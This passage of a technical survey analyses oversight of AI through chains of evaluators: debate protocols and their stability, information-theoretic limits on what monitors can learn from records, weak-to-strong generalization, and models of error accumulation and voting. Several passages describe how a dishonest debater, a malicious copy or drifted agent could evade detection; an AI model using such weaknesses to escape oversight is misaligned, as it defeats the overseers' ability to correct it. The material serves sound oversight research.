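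The main theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the number of levels of recursion, and let ρ measure how sensitive Alice's argument is to errors in its subclaims. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that ρ limits its sensitivity at every step, then on nearly all questions she can earn an average of at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

against any Bob. For any strategy of Alice's, there is also a Bob who holds her average reward to at most

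*p*/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where *p* is the share of main questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that shrinks as Bob uses more computation. An Alice who is right 60% of the time can therefore earn only about 60% of what an Alice who is always right can earn, plus the margin. Training that rewards Alice, against a Bob who responds well to her, should push her toward correct answers. The first preprint's main theorem contained an error, which a 2026 revision corrected.

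### What stability demands

An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subanswer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the errors coincide. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 steps that all have to hold, one error is enough to break the argument, so ρ is 100. A 1% doubt about each step can then add up to complete doubt about the conclusion, and Bob can exploit this against an honest Alice by lowering his probability for each step very slightly.

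Stability also determines whether the protocol saves any work. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ. With twelve studies at each of three levels and ρ equal to 4, training needs on the order of 64 debates, compared with 1,728 pieces of evidence at the bottom. When every step has to hold, ρᵈ equals the number of steps, so the protocol saves no work over checking steps at random. It has the clearest advantage for conclusions with several separate lines of support, and it handles the 100-step argument worst.

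If an argument is unstable, Bob can still stop a dishonest Alice from profiting, but an honest Alice may earn too little to affect training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. The exception is when Alice makes a weak argument stable by taking a majority vote over many pieces of evidence, because safety then requires the evidence to be independent, which the protocol does not check.

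A forum note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, examines what happens when the evidence shares a hidden weakness. Extra evidence from the same faulty source adds nothing, just as extra evaluators add nothing if they share an error. With a correlation of only 0.01 between errors, any number of votes counts for at most about 100 independent ones. The author says that no specialist has checked the note, but this part of the arithmetic is standard.

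The proof also leaves open whether anyone can train Bob. It builds him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could distinguish them from the truth, which nobody could do in practice because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and gives an upper bound on how large he has to be, but the bound grows very fast with the number of subclaims. One factor in the bound is about 500 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten.

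### Tests and criticism of the protocol

Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) trained language models as both prover and estimator, but the models learned little. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about long passages, with more capable commercial models in place of the human judge. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend, and its prover's behavior barely changed. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted away from the question, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could see the passage.

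Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, rather than to scale alone. Their experiment can't establish that, because its small models could not reliably split a claim into relevant parts, and the largest trained for only 120 iterations. They did not test hidden flaws, and they do not regard the result as a refutation of the protocol. It is still a warning that ordinary training may not find a good strategy even when one exists.

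Barnes raised a different objection when Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol from *Prover-Estimator Debate* to other alignment researchers. She praised the formal work but said it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. She said a judge could always stay safe by rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was accepting the honest arguments that look the same. She did not think the protocol solved her original examples. Irving also said in that discussion that Bob needs roughly the same knowledge and abilities as Alice. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may find arguments that Bob cannot defend against. This requirement suits a debate between two copies of one model better than a chain in which each system judges a stronger successor.

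### Losses from dividing the task

The argument from decomposition is that a chain can fail even when every step in it is correct, because some tasks depend on how the parts fit together. In the hospital example, two departments might each write a sound plan for moving their records while both rely on the same backup server on the same weekend. A reviewer who reads only one of the plans has no reason to object. Barnes and Christiano saw something similar in debates where every claim was true but the overall impression was misleading. They responded by adding a question at each round about which answer the claims, taken together, best supported. That can catch a conflict that is visible in the short answers the judge sees, but not one that is lost when the parts are summarized.

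Some knowledge may also not break down usefully into steps. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from seeing many cases. They think experts can justifiably be 90% sure of far more answers than they could defend, in a reasonable time, through steps a layperson can check. A radiologist, for example, might recognize a tumor reliably but explain the judgment poorly. The evaluator must then either reject the judgment, so that the chain loses the radiologist's knowledge, or accept it unchecked.

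For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply proofs that a computer can verify, leaving debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Barnes and Christiano considered ways to trust what models learn from data without requiring an argument for each judgment. That might recover the radiologist's knowledge, but people would then have to check how a model generalizes instead of its individual conclusions.

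### What would have to be false

A chain can fail in several ways, and ruling out one would not make a long chain safe. The pessimistic view would be wrong about long chains only if all the following premises were false.

One assumption behind this view is that small imitation errors affect the properties that matter most. That assumption would be weakened if models trained to copy trustworthy evaluators lost some skill over several generations but did not acquire hidden aims or other harmful behavior. Even if a few such errors did occur, the view could still hold if overseers had no way to notice them. Researchers could test this by planting harmful aims in models and checking whether a slightly more capable overseer with access to the models' internal workings finds those aims reliably, including in unfamiliar situations.

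The view also assumes that important conclusions depend on long arguments with little redundancy, and that trained critics cannot find the flaws in them. It would be evidence against this if critics kept finding planted flaws as arguments grew longer, while judges still accepted honest arguments of the same length. Numerical models of chains and experiments on critiques of critiques help show how quickly accuracy falls with depth, but they do not always include an opponent trying to hide something.

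The last premise is that dividing up a task loses something that more help cannot recover. Christiano's proposed experiment is still a good test of this. In it, workers who each have a short time and a partial view would attempt problems that normally take one expert a long time. If enough of them together matched the expert, and could tell when their combined answer was wrong, the argument from decomposition would fail for that kind of task.

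## The view that recursion cannot know more than what enters it from outside

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about most of amplification, but both accepted that without an outside score it cannot reach conclusions that its human participants would not eventually reach by themselves. The third view generalizes this into the rule that a chain of evaluators cannot learn anything about its target that did not come from outside the chain. The rule rests on a theorem that nobody disputes, but people disagree about how much the theorem covers.

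### The data-processing inequality

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a yes-or-no fact X is equally likely to be true or false, knowing it for certain provides one bit. A judge, Y, who reports X correctly 90% of the time, whether X is true or false, provides about 0.53 bits. Suppose a model, Z, learns about X only from this judge and gets the judge's report wrong 10% of the time. Z is then right about X 82% of the time and has about 0.32 bits of information about it.

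Under the data-processing inequality, the second figure can never exceed the first. If Z depends on X only through Y, which mathematicians write as X → Y → Z, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I stands for mutual information. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, call this the usual method for proving that something is impossible in information theory.

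In the hospital example, the manager never considers a plan's backups, so her verdicts carry no information about whether they would work. A reward model that learns about the plans only from those verdicts carries none either, however large it is and however long it trains.

### A model that trains on its own output

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* applies the inequality to a model that writes its own training data. Let Pₜ be the model's parameters after round *t*, and let X be the capability it is supposed to acquire. The model uses Pₜ to generate data Qₜ, and training on Qₜ turns Pₜ into Pₜ₊₁. Assume that neither step receives any signal about X from elsewhere, and that any randomness in them is unrelated to X. Then

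I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ, Qₜ; X) = I(Pₜ; X).

The first part is the data-processing inequality. The second part holds because data generated from the parameters contain no information about X that the parameters lack. Applying the argument to each round shows that no later model has more information about X than the first. The result does not depend on how the model generates data or trains.

This result applies to a recursive chain if each generation judges the outputs that train the next and no person, experiment or document provides input. If the manager judges plans in every round, the result no longer applies, because her verdicts come from outside the chain. The chain can then learn whatever can be inferred from her verdicts, but that still does not include anything about the backups.

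Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that a successor trained only to reproduce its predecessor's outputs can at best become the same model. Random sampling can make the successor differ, but some further criterion is needed to make the difference an improvement. Sampling also tends to reduce variety. In a simplified model where each generation copies the frequencies in *N* samples from the last, average diversity falls by a fraction 1/*N* each round. With 100 samples, half of it is gone after about 69 rounds.

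They also calculate how much outside information would correct such a loop. Suppose a fraction αₜ of each update comes from a fixed, correct reference and the rest from the current model. The share of the original error left after *t* rounds is

(1 − α₀)(1 − α₁) … (1 − αₜ₋₁).

If the outside fractions at successive levels are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error shrinks toward zero even though the fractions do too. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the original error remains forever. A chain could therefore rely less and less on outside information and still eliminate the error in the long run, as long as the sum of the fractions grows without limit. The calculation assumes that the reference is right, which is hard to ensure when the reference is human judgment.

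The experiments in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* at first seem to contradict its theorem. The researchers let a model with 4 billion parameters write its own questions and train on the answers it gave most often, and they stopped the loop when new rounds added little. The model's average score on seven math benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 53.6, although nobody supplied correct answers during training. Adding outside questions, which the model still had to answer for itself, raised the score by another 2.1 points. In a simpler version that ran for 15 rounds, accuracy peaked at 43% in the fourth round and fell to 29% by the last, even though the researchers graded answers against the true ones in that run. A model can apparently improve without outside information, and having it does not guarantee improvement.

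### How a signal fades through noisy levels

The basic inequality allows a chain to keep everything it starts with. Real evaluators make mistakes, so some information disappears at each level. Evans and Schulman (1999), in *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, worked out how much for computers built from unreliable parts, a problem that the mathematician John von Neumann had studied. If a level reverses a yes-or-no verdict with probability *e*, the share of the information that survives it is at most

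(1 − 2*e*)².

If each level has a 10% error rate, at most 64% of the information survives one level, about 11% survives five and about 1% survives ten. Polyanskiy and Wu connect bounds of this kind to a channel that sometimes delivers nothing. A level with that error rate is no more informative than one that passes the verdict on perfectly 64% of the time and otherwise leaves a blank.

Errors often run more in one direction than the other. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, proves the general version, in which a level turns "no" into "yes" with probability *a* and "yes" into "no" with probability *b*. The surviving share is then at most

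1 − (√(*b*(1 − *a*)) + √(*a*(1 − *b*)))².

Suppose an evaluator approves a share *a* of good plans and rejects a share *b* of bad ones. If *a* and *b* add up to 1, the evaluator's verdicts give no information about which plans are good. For example, an evaluator who approves 95% of good plans and 95% of bad ones has *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.05.

A fact can reach the final evaluator by several routes, and this can make up for the losses. The information that arrives is at most the sum of what each route could carry, and each route's share shrinks with every level on it. If every evaluator draws on *k* reports from the level below, the number of routes grows by a factor of *k* per level. Branching can therefore offset the noise only if

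*k*(1 − 2*e*)² > 1.

With two reports per evaluator, the error rate has to be below about 14.6%, and with three, below about 21.1%. If this condition fails, a verdict that depends on many separate facts cannot be reliable. By Sun's theorem, a tree of this kind whose conclusion depends on 100 facts could not guarantee being right more than about 56% of the time. Even when the condition is met, errors require a deeper tree. With two reports per evaluator and 5% errors, a large tree has to be at least about 1.4 times as deep as an error-free one. Von Neumann had shown that when errors are rare enough, a reliable circuit only has to be deeper by a constant factor.

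The same threshold applies to a message traveling in the other direction. Suppose one person passes a yes-or-no instruction to *d* others, each of them passes it to *d* more, and every copy has an independent chance *e* of reversal. Harry Kesten and Bernt Stigum asked in 1966 whether someone who sees only the bottom row could work out the original instruction. *Broadcasting on trees near criticality* (2020) proves that the bottom row allows a better-than-chance guess at any depth if *d*(1 − 2*e*)² is greater than 1. *Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction* (2012) shows that otherwise the bottom row's information about the instruction disappears as the tree gets deeper. With 15% errors and two recipients each, the product is 0.98, so the instruction is eventually lost. With three recipients each, it is 1.47, which is enough for a better-than-chance guess.

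These thresholds assume that errors are independent and that each evaluator sees only the reports from the level below. If an evaluator at the tenth level also reads the original document, information can reach it through only one noisy step, and up to 64% can get through instead of 1%. So it matters whether evaluators high in the chain can go back to the original evidence, as people checking the book summaries could.

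### What a monitor cannot learn from the record

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, prove a limit that does not depend on noise. They consider an AI system that keeps an internal record of every input, state, output and log it can read. The system drifts if it pursues a goal other than the one authorized by its principal, the person or institution entitled to set its goal. Their Proposition 1 makes two assumptions.

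1. Two possible runs leave exactly the same record, but the goal has drifted in one and not in the other.
2. The monitor reads only that record.

Under these assumptions, any monitor receives identical input from both runs, so it gives both the same verdict and is wrong about one of them. Adding monitors that read the same record does not help.

Suppose a coding agent has to update a particular service that it can reach only through an alias. In one possible run the alias points to the right service, and in another it points to a different one. If the agent receives the same responses in both runs, its logs cannot show which service it changed. Similarly, a checker who reads only a scientific paper cannot tell whether a complete-looking citation refers to a real work. Li and colleagues use the term "anchor" for the point where the missing information enters. The added information is enough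 exactly when any two possible runs with the same record and the same added information need the same verdict.

The proof is a few lines long, and the proposition matters only where its first assumption holds, which Li and colleagues say must be shown for each deployment. The assumption fails when a computer checks a formal proof, because the record contains everything the verdict depends on, so two runs with identical records cannot call for different verdicts. Where the assumption holds, statistical monitoring can still flag unusual records, and with reliable labels for a sample of cases it can achieve a known error rate on average, but it cannot tell apart two runs with identical records.

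The proposition also does not show that the missing information has to come from a person. If the coding agent can read an authenticated identifier for the service, the ambiguity disappears. Li and colleagues have a separate reason for concluding that human judgment cannot be eliminated, which is that only people or institutions have the authority to set the goals of systems meant to serve them. Better instruments could give an AI evaluator the information it lacks, but not that authority.

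### Information and computation

These results do not show that an evaluator can never do better than the base evaluator it started from. A mathematical proof, for example, adds no information to its axioms, yet it can settle a question that has been open for centuries. The axioms already determine the answer, so there is no remaining uncertainty of the kind that mutual information measures, but people still need computation to reach it.

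Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a search through a list. In a version with 1,024 closed boxes, one of which holds a prize, the row of boxes determines where the prize is, and learning its location provides 10 bits of information. An evaluator with time to open only 32 boxes gains about 0.36 bits on average. If an assistant with more time opens them all and names the right box, the evaluator can confirm the answer by opening that box and gains all 10 bits, even though the assistant has added no information that was not already in the row. If the assistant names the wrong box, the evaluator loses only the time it takes to open it.

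Usable information is the part of the total information that a particular person or model can extract with limited time and skill. Zenil and colleagues define a version of it, accessible information, as the most that any procedure can extract within a given computing budget. It grows with the budget but can never exceed the total. An assistant can therefore increase the information usable to an evaluator, who can then know things they did not know unaided, without increasing the total.

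Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further and describe information as something that computation can create. Their main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games from the rules alone. The rules and the training method are simple to describe, so by standard measures the program learned almost nothing, even though it came to play better than any person. Finzi and colleagues propose a new measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Zenil and colleagues keep the standard measure and say that the learner gained access to what the rules already implied. The two accounts differ mainly in what they call information, and neither treats the inequality as a limit on skill.

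AlphaZero, like AlphaGo, still relied on the rules of the game to determine who won. Zenil and colleagues cite proof checkers and measured running times as similar outside tests. All of these reject a bad candidate regardless of how the model rates it. The hospital has no comparable test for most aspects of a plan.

This also helps to explain how the model improved by training on its own majority answers. The correct answer to a math problem follows from the problem, and the model could already reach many of the correct answers some of the time. Voting uses extra computation to find the answer the model reaches most often. When that answer is wrong, training on it reinforces the mistake, which is one reason to expect the gains to run out.

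The complexity result in "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) applies the same idea to a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work. By judging a single answer, with any evidence that fits in a short message, the judge can settle problems in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. Each further turn adds a quantifier, and with a polynomial number of turns the judge can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take.

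The construction works like a game. Take a statement of the form

∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … φ(*x*₁, …, *x*₁₀₀),

where each *x* is a yes-or-no choice and φ is a formula that is easy to evaluate once all the choices are known. The debater who claims the statement is true makes the "there exists" choices, and the opponent makes the "for all" choices. After 100 turns the judge evaluates φ once. If the statement is true, the first debater can always win, and if it is false, the second can. The judge looks at one combination out of about 10³⁰, and the winner reveals the answer provided both debaters play perfectly.

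The debate game adds no new information, since the formula φ determined the answer from the start. The judge can reach answers it could not compute alone because the debaters do the searching. But the result also requires the judge to evaluate φ correctly. If φ includes a claim such as "this drug is safe for children" and neither the judge nor the debaters have any evidence on it, more turns of debate cannot settle it.

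There are limits on computation too. Li and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide, for every possible system, whether it will keep its goal forever. For any computer program, they construct a system that simulates the program and switches goals if the program ever stops. An algorithm that could always predict the switch would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. The system's description determines its future, but no general method can work out from every such description whether the goal will change. This limit applies only to an unlimited future, because a simulation can show whether the goal changes within any fixed number of steps.

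Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use another of von Neumann's ideas to suggest that self-improvement need not degenerate. He thought that machines below some critical level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that for language models the threshold depends on whether a system can access and use an adequate description of its own workings, and they find no evidence that current models can. Von Neumann never defined the threshold precisely, and he assumed his machines had a practically unlimited supply of parts. His idea also does not explain how a more complex successor would learn what its makers want.

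### Students that outperform their teachers

Burns and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model at the level of GPT-4, trained only on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them, according to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). For example, suppose the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 90% if trained on correct labels. If the strong model scores 80% after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered two thirds of the gap.

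This does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the labels are not the student's only source. The student already learned a great deal from its pretraining text, so the limit is the information in the labels and that text together:

I(X; student) ≤ I(X; labels, pretraining).

If a weak model labels film reviews as positive or negative and makes random mistakes, a strong model that can already interpret reviews can still learn the intended distinction from those labels. The mistakes fit no simple pattern, so the strong model is unlikely to learn them. But if the weak model labels every sarcastic review as positive, the mistakes form a pattern that the strong model may copy.

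Later theory supports a similar distinction between kinds of error. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) separates a teacher's error into variance, which depends on the examples it saw, and bias, which remains whatever the sample. In the simplified networks it studies, a student can always improve faster than its teacher as training resources grow if variance dominates the teacher's error. The student can also reduce bias under some conditions.

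The gains can be large. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found conditions in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's a hundredfold. This matches a lower bound from earlier work, so the student's error cannot shrink any faster in such networks. Under other conditions, they found smaller gains or none.

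The student also does not need to be larger than the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies a student and a teacher that fit the same kind of linear model by the same rule. The student sees only a limited number of examples labeled by the teacher, so it cannot copy the teacher exactly. It can outperform the teacher if what it fails to copy is mostly noise. None of these students was pretrained on a large body of text, as a language model is. They benefit because a preference for simple answers happens to suit the target, and that preference, like pretraining, does not come from the teacher's labels.

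The theory covers only one round of training, in models much simpler than language models. If errors squared at every generation, a 10% error could fall to 1% and then to 0.01%. But the errors that survive the first round are probably those the student is biased toward, and a second student with the same biases would be unlikely to remove them.

In a related approach, easy-to-hard generalization, people supervise a model on questions they can judge accurately and rely on it to extend what it learned to questions they cannot judge. The model learns from the easy labels what kind of answer to give, while the knowledge it needs for hard questions comes from pretraining and computation. However, "give the correct answer" and "give the answer this evaluator would believe" can produce the same answers on every easy question. When they do, the labels cannot show which rule the model has learned,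 and adding more easy questions does not help. Distinguishing the two rules would require a few hard questions with independently known answers, or a way to inspect the model's reasoning.

### Where the limit binds

An experiment on user feedback gives a rough measure of how often a model lacks outside information and how often it only needs to use what it has. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers, for instance by reversing cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. They then asked two models to improve the answers, with and without simulated user feedback. The larger model fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it, while the smaller one fixed 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it. So the larger model already had what it needed in most cases, and the smaller one failed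 partly for lack of ability.

With complaints from real conversations, the larger model resolved 70% of issues without feedback and 89% with it, while the smaller one resolved 26% and 53%. These figures are less reliable because a model decided whether each revision had addressed the complaint, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check. The test also favored revisions written with the complaint in view.

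Evaluators had trouble with the same cases. When only the revision written with feedback had solved the problem, a stronger model acting as judge preferred that revision in 54.6% of the larger model's planted-error cases and 34% of its real-error cases, though the judge could also declare a tie. In another test, the larger model judged pairs of the smaller model's revisions, only one of which had fixed the planted error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the error by itself, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. It could recognize many corrections it could not have made by itself, but it judged less accurately where it lacked information.

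The limit matters little for questions of mathematics and logic, or for code with a complete specification, because the question itself determines the answer. Chains can still fail on such questions if they lack enough computation or if the judge misses a hidden flaw, as in obfuscated arguments.

What a chain of evaluators can learn about the world depends on the evidence it can reach. Evaluators might combine thousands of medical papers and notice a connection that no reader had seen, since the evidence was already there. But if nobody has tried restoring a particular hospital's records from its backups, they cannot work out whether it will succeed unless they can run the test themselves. An AI system with access to instruments could collect such evidence without a person, and by this argument that evidence would count as information from outside.

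The limit is strictest for the intentions of particular people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that applied only to one user, such as that of someone who asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. A model can know a great deal about pasta and about people in general and still not know this preference unless it asks the person or observes what they do. The answer may be unreliable, since people do not always know or say what they want, but no number of further evaluators can replace it.

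Values raise a further problem because some questions about them have no answer yet. Li and colleagues distinguish clarifying what someone already intends, which can be done by asking, from establishing or revising a goal, which requires authority as well as information. If the hospital has not decided how many hours without patient records it would accept to save money, the chain has no preference to discover. More levels of evaluation can set out the arguments on each side, but if the chain settles the question, it has made the decision for the hospital.

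## Quantitative models of how errors add up over levels

Evaluators can make mistakes even when they have all the evidence they need. How much accuracy a chain loses to these mistakes depends on how often each level introduces one, how often a later level corrects it, and how often several evaluators make the same one. Models that treat these quantities differently can produce very different forecasts from the same error rate. The same arithmetic applies to levels within one evaluation and to generations of training.

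### Chains that never correct a mistake

In the simplest model, each level does its part correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance that all *n* levels succeed is

*p*ⁿ.

If each level errs 5% of the time, a chain of ten succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). To keep a ten-level chain 95% reliable, each level could err only about 0.5% of the time.

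This is too harsh for yes-or-no verdicts, because a second mistake can undo the first. If each level reverses the verdict with probability *e*, the final verdict matches the original one with probability

(1 + (1 − 2*e*)ⁿ)/2.

If each level independently flips a binary verdict 5% of the time, the final verdict has a 67% chance of being correct after ten levels. This is higher than the 60% chance that no level makes an error, because an even number of flips restores the correct verdict. As more levels are added, accuracy approaches 50%, the same as a coin toss, but never falls below it.

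In an early test, GPT-3's accuracy fell as arithmetic problems became more deeply nested. EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* reports that the 2020 model, working in steps, solved 66% of problems with one layer of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. If each extra layer had cut accuracy by the same proportion as the first, the last two figures would have been 44% and 29%. Accuracy may have fallen faster than that because deeper problems contain more operations.

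But GPT-3 did far worse when it had to answer directly, getting 15%, 4% and 2% right. At three layers, working in steps was more than ten times as accurate, although it still failed most of the time. Errors can therefore add up quickly over a chain of steps that is still much more accurate than a direct answer.

### Levels that correct some mistakes

The next model lets each level repair earlier mistakes. Suppose a level spoils a correct judgment with probability *s* and mends a wrong one with probability *c*. If *w*ₙ is the share of wrong judgments after *n* levels, then

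*w*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *c*)*w*ₙ + *s*(1 − *w*ₙ).

The error stops changing when levels mend as many judgments as they spoil, which happens at

*w* = *s*/(*s* + *c*).

With *s* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.2, the error rate settles at 20%. Starting from perfect judgments, it reaches 5% after one level, about 15% after five and about 19% after ten. Starting from judgments that are 40% wrong, it falls to about 21% after ten. Each level removes a quarter of the remaining distance to 20%, so a chain that starts badly improves, but one that starts with a careful expert soon loses most of that advantage.

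The level at which the error rate settles depends only on the ratio between how often levels fix wrong judgments and how often they spoil right ones. Halving the rate of spoiling has the same effect as doubling the rate of fixing, and either would lower a settled error rate of 20% to about 11%. For the error rate to settle at 5%, levels have to be 19 times as likely to fix a wrong judgment as to spoil a right one. If they spoil 1% of right judgments, for example, they have to fix 19% of wrong ones.

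An evaluator can correct wrong verdicts more often than it spoils right ones only if it looks at something besides the verdict it receives. An evaluator who sees only the word "approved" cannot tell whether to change it, so it changes right and wrong verdicts at the same rate. Then *s* equals *c* and the error settles at 50%, as it does for a signal that passes through many noisy levels. An evaluator who rereads the hospital's plan might notice a missing backup test.

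The repair model is optimistic in two ways. First, it keeps the rates fixed, although each level judges harder work than the last. If the chance of correcting an error fell from 20% to 5% while the chance of making a correct judgment wrong stayed at 5%, the error rate would rise toward 50%. Second, the model assumes that later levels can correct any mistake. Suppose one new mistake in ten is permanent, for instance because it corrupts an assistant that then hides the corruption. At the original rates of 20% and 5%, about 4% of chains are permanently wrong after ten levels and about 34% after a hundred, and the share keeps rising toward 100% as levels are added.

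### Voting among copies

Amplification makes errors more common at first, because it relies on many copies of a model. If a team of ten copies fails whenever any copy fails, and each copy fails 1% of the time, the team fails almost 10% of the time. A new model that imitates the team then starts the next round with that error rate. Even if the first model fails on only one question in a million, six such rounds raise the failure rate to about 63%.

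Christiano proposed offsetting this with reliability amplification, which combines several copies into a group that is less likely to go wrong than any one of them. His essay *Universality and security amplification* gives the example of a copy of himself that has an urge to destroy the world on one day in a million. A large group of copies might act on such an urge only one day in a billion, because it would rarely contain more than one bad copy.

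In his procedure, three copies discuss a question and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. In the best case, this works like a majority vote, which fails only if at least two copies fail. If each fails independently with probability *e*, the group fails with probability

3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³ = 3*e*² − 2*e*³.

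An error rate of 10% becomes 2.8%, and an error rate of 1% becomes 0.03%.

Now suppose every member of the ten-copy team is a voting group of three. If each copy has a 1% error rate, each group fails 0.03% of the time and the team about 0.3% of the time, so the next model can start out more reliable than the last. If each copy has a 5% error rate, each group fails 0.7% of the time and the team about 7%, so errors grow. The break-even error rate is about 3.5%. Below that, errors shrink because voting roughly squares a small error rate, while teamwork only multiplies it by ten. The calculation leaves out any error that training adds.

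Voting also reduces ability, because copies arguing over proposals have less time to think about the question. Christiano therefore compared how each procedure affects ability and the failure rate. Suppose a round of teamwork makes failures ten times as common and a round of voting makes them a hundred times rarer. One round of voting then offsets the added failures from two rounds of teamwork, and the chain makes progress if those two rounds add more ability than the voting takes away. Christiano thought such a net gain quite plausible but not certain.

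The vote also has to separate good answers from bad ones, which is harder when a question has many good answers. In Christiano's example, there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks among them at random. If copies with good answers can't recognize one another's answers as good, no vote can push the error below 1%. On a long project, three copies may also have three different plans in mind. Once the group acts on one copy's plan, the others can't take over if that copy fails, unless the group has agreed on a plan that all of them understand.

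The copies also need roughly equal abilities. If each of three copies has a small chance *e* of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is nearly 3*e*. The other two can outvote a malicious copy and still choose well if it is no smarter than they are. But a much smarter malicious copy can tip the choice between the other two proposals toward the one with a flaw that the other copies can't see.

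Christiano noted that training on rewards provides some reliability without a vote. If the overseer scores actions from 0 to 1 and gives a wildly wrong score 1% of the time, the average reward for any action changes by at most 0.01. A policy trained on those rewards should still avoid actions that usually get very low scores. This protects against random lapses but does little if the overseer consistently overrates a particular kind of action, because the policy can then seek out that kind.

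### Errors that voting cannot remove

Copies of the same model tend to find the same questions difficult. Christiano's essay separates random failures in a copy, which a group can tolerate, from failures that the situation causes. Majority voting makes the group worse on questions that each copy usually gets wrong. If each of three copies independently has a 60% chance of being wrong on a question, their majority vote is wrong about 65% of the time.

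Suppose each copy is wrong in 5% of cases, including the 1% of all cases where every copy makes the same mistake, and the remaining errors are independent. A majority vote among three copies is then wrong about 1.5% of the time, compared with 0.7% if all the errors were independent.

If each subquestion given to a ten-copy team has a 1% chance of an error that all the voters share, the team goes wrong almost 10% of the time, no matter how many copies vote. If the next model learns those mistakes, all its copies share them, and the next team goes wrong about 63% of the time. The favorable result for copies with error rates below 3.5% therefore applies only to independent errors. Shared errors grow roughly tenfold each round until something other than voting catches them.

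The other limit comes from mistakes in the vote itself. In a chain of evaluators, someone has to combine the three judgments and pass on the result, and may get it wrong. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, studied this problem for computers. He considered components that take the majority of three inputs but reverse the result with probability ε. If each input is wrong with probability *a*, the output is wrong with probability

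ε + (1 − 2ε)(3*a*² − 2*a*³).

Over many layers of such components, the error settles at about 5.9% when ε is 5%, 14.6% when ε is 10%, and 31.1% when ε is 15%. It can never fall below ε, because the last component can make its own mistake. When ε is one in six or more, the error rises toward 50% and the original verdict is lost.

The limit of one in six comes from comparing the effects of voting and noise. If three voters are each right 51% of the time, their majority is right about 51.5% of the time, so voting multiplies a slight advantage over chance by about 1.5. Noise at rate ε multiplies that advantage by (1 − 2ε), which is two thirds when ε is one sixth. The two effects then cancel, and with any more noise the advantage shrinks at every layer.

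Von Neumann knew this limit for preserving a single yes-or-no value, but his proof that noisy components can carry out general computations covered noise only up to 0.73%. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Hajek and Weller, 1991) proved that one in six is the exact limit for both tasks, and that no other component with three inputs can do better than majority voting at or above it. The result applies when each component's output goes to only one later component. The one-in-six limit is stricter than the information-theoretic limit of about 21% for three reports per evaluator, which showed only that reliability is impossible above that rate.

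More voters raise the tolerable error rate, but slowly. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) gives the exact threshold for any odd number of inputs, which is about 23% for five and 27% for seven.

Hajek and Weller's positive result assumes that every component fails at the same, exactly known rate. If rates can vary below some ceiling, the proofs they cite guarantee reliable computation only when that ceiling is about 8.4% or lower. Their negative result does not assume equal or exactly known rates. Human and AI evaluators do not have fixed failure rates, so the positive result applies to them less directly than the negative result does.

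The table compares how often the result is right under each model described so far, assuming a 5% chance of error at each level and perfect judgments at the start.

| Model | After 1 level | After 10 levels | After 50 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mistake ruins the result | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| Each mistake reverses a yes-or-no verdict | 95% | 67% | 50% |
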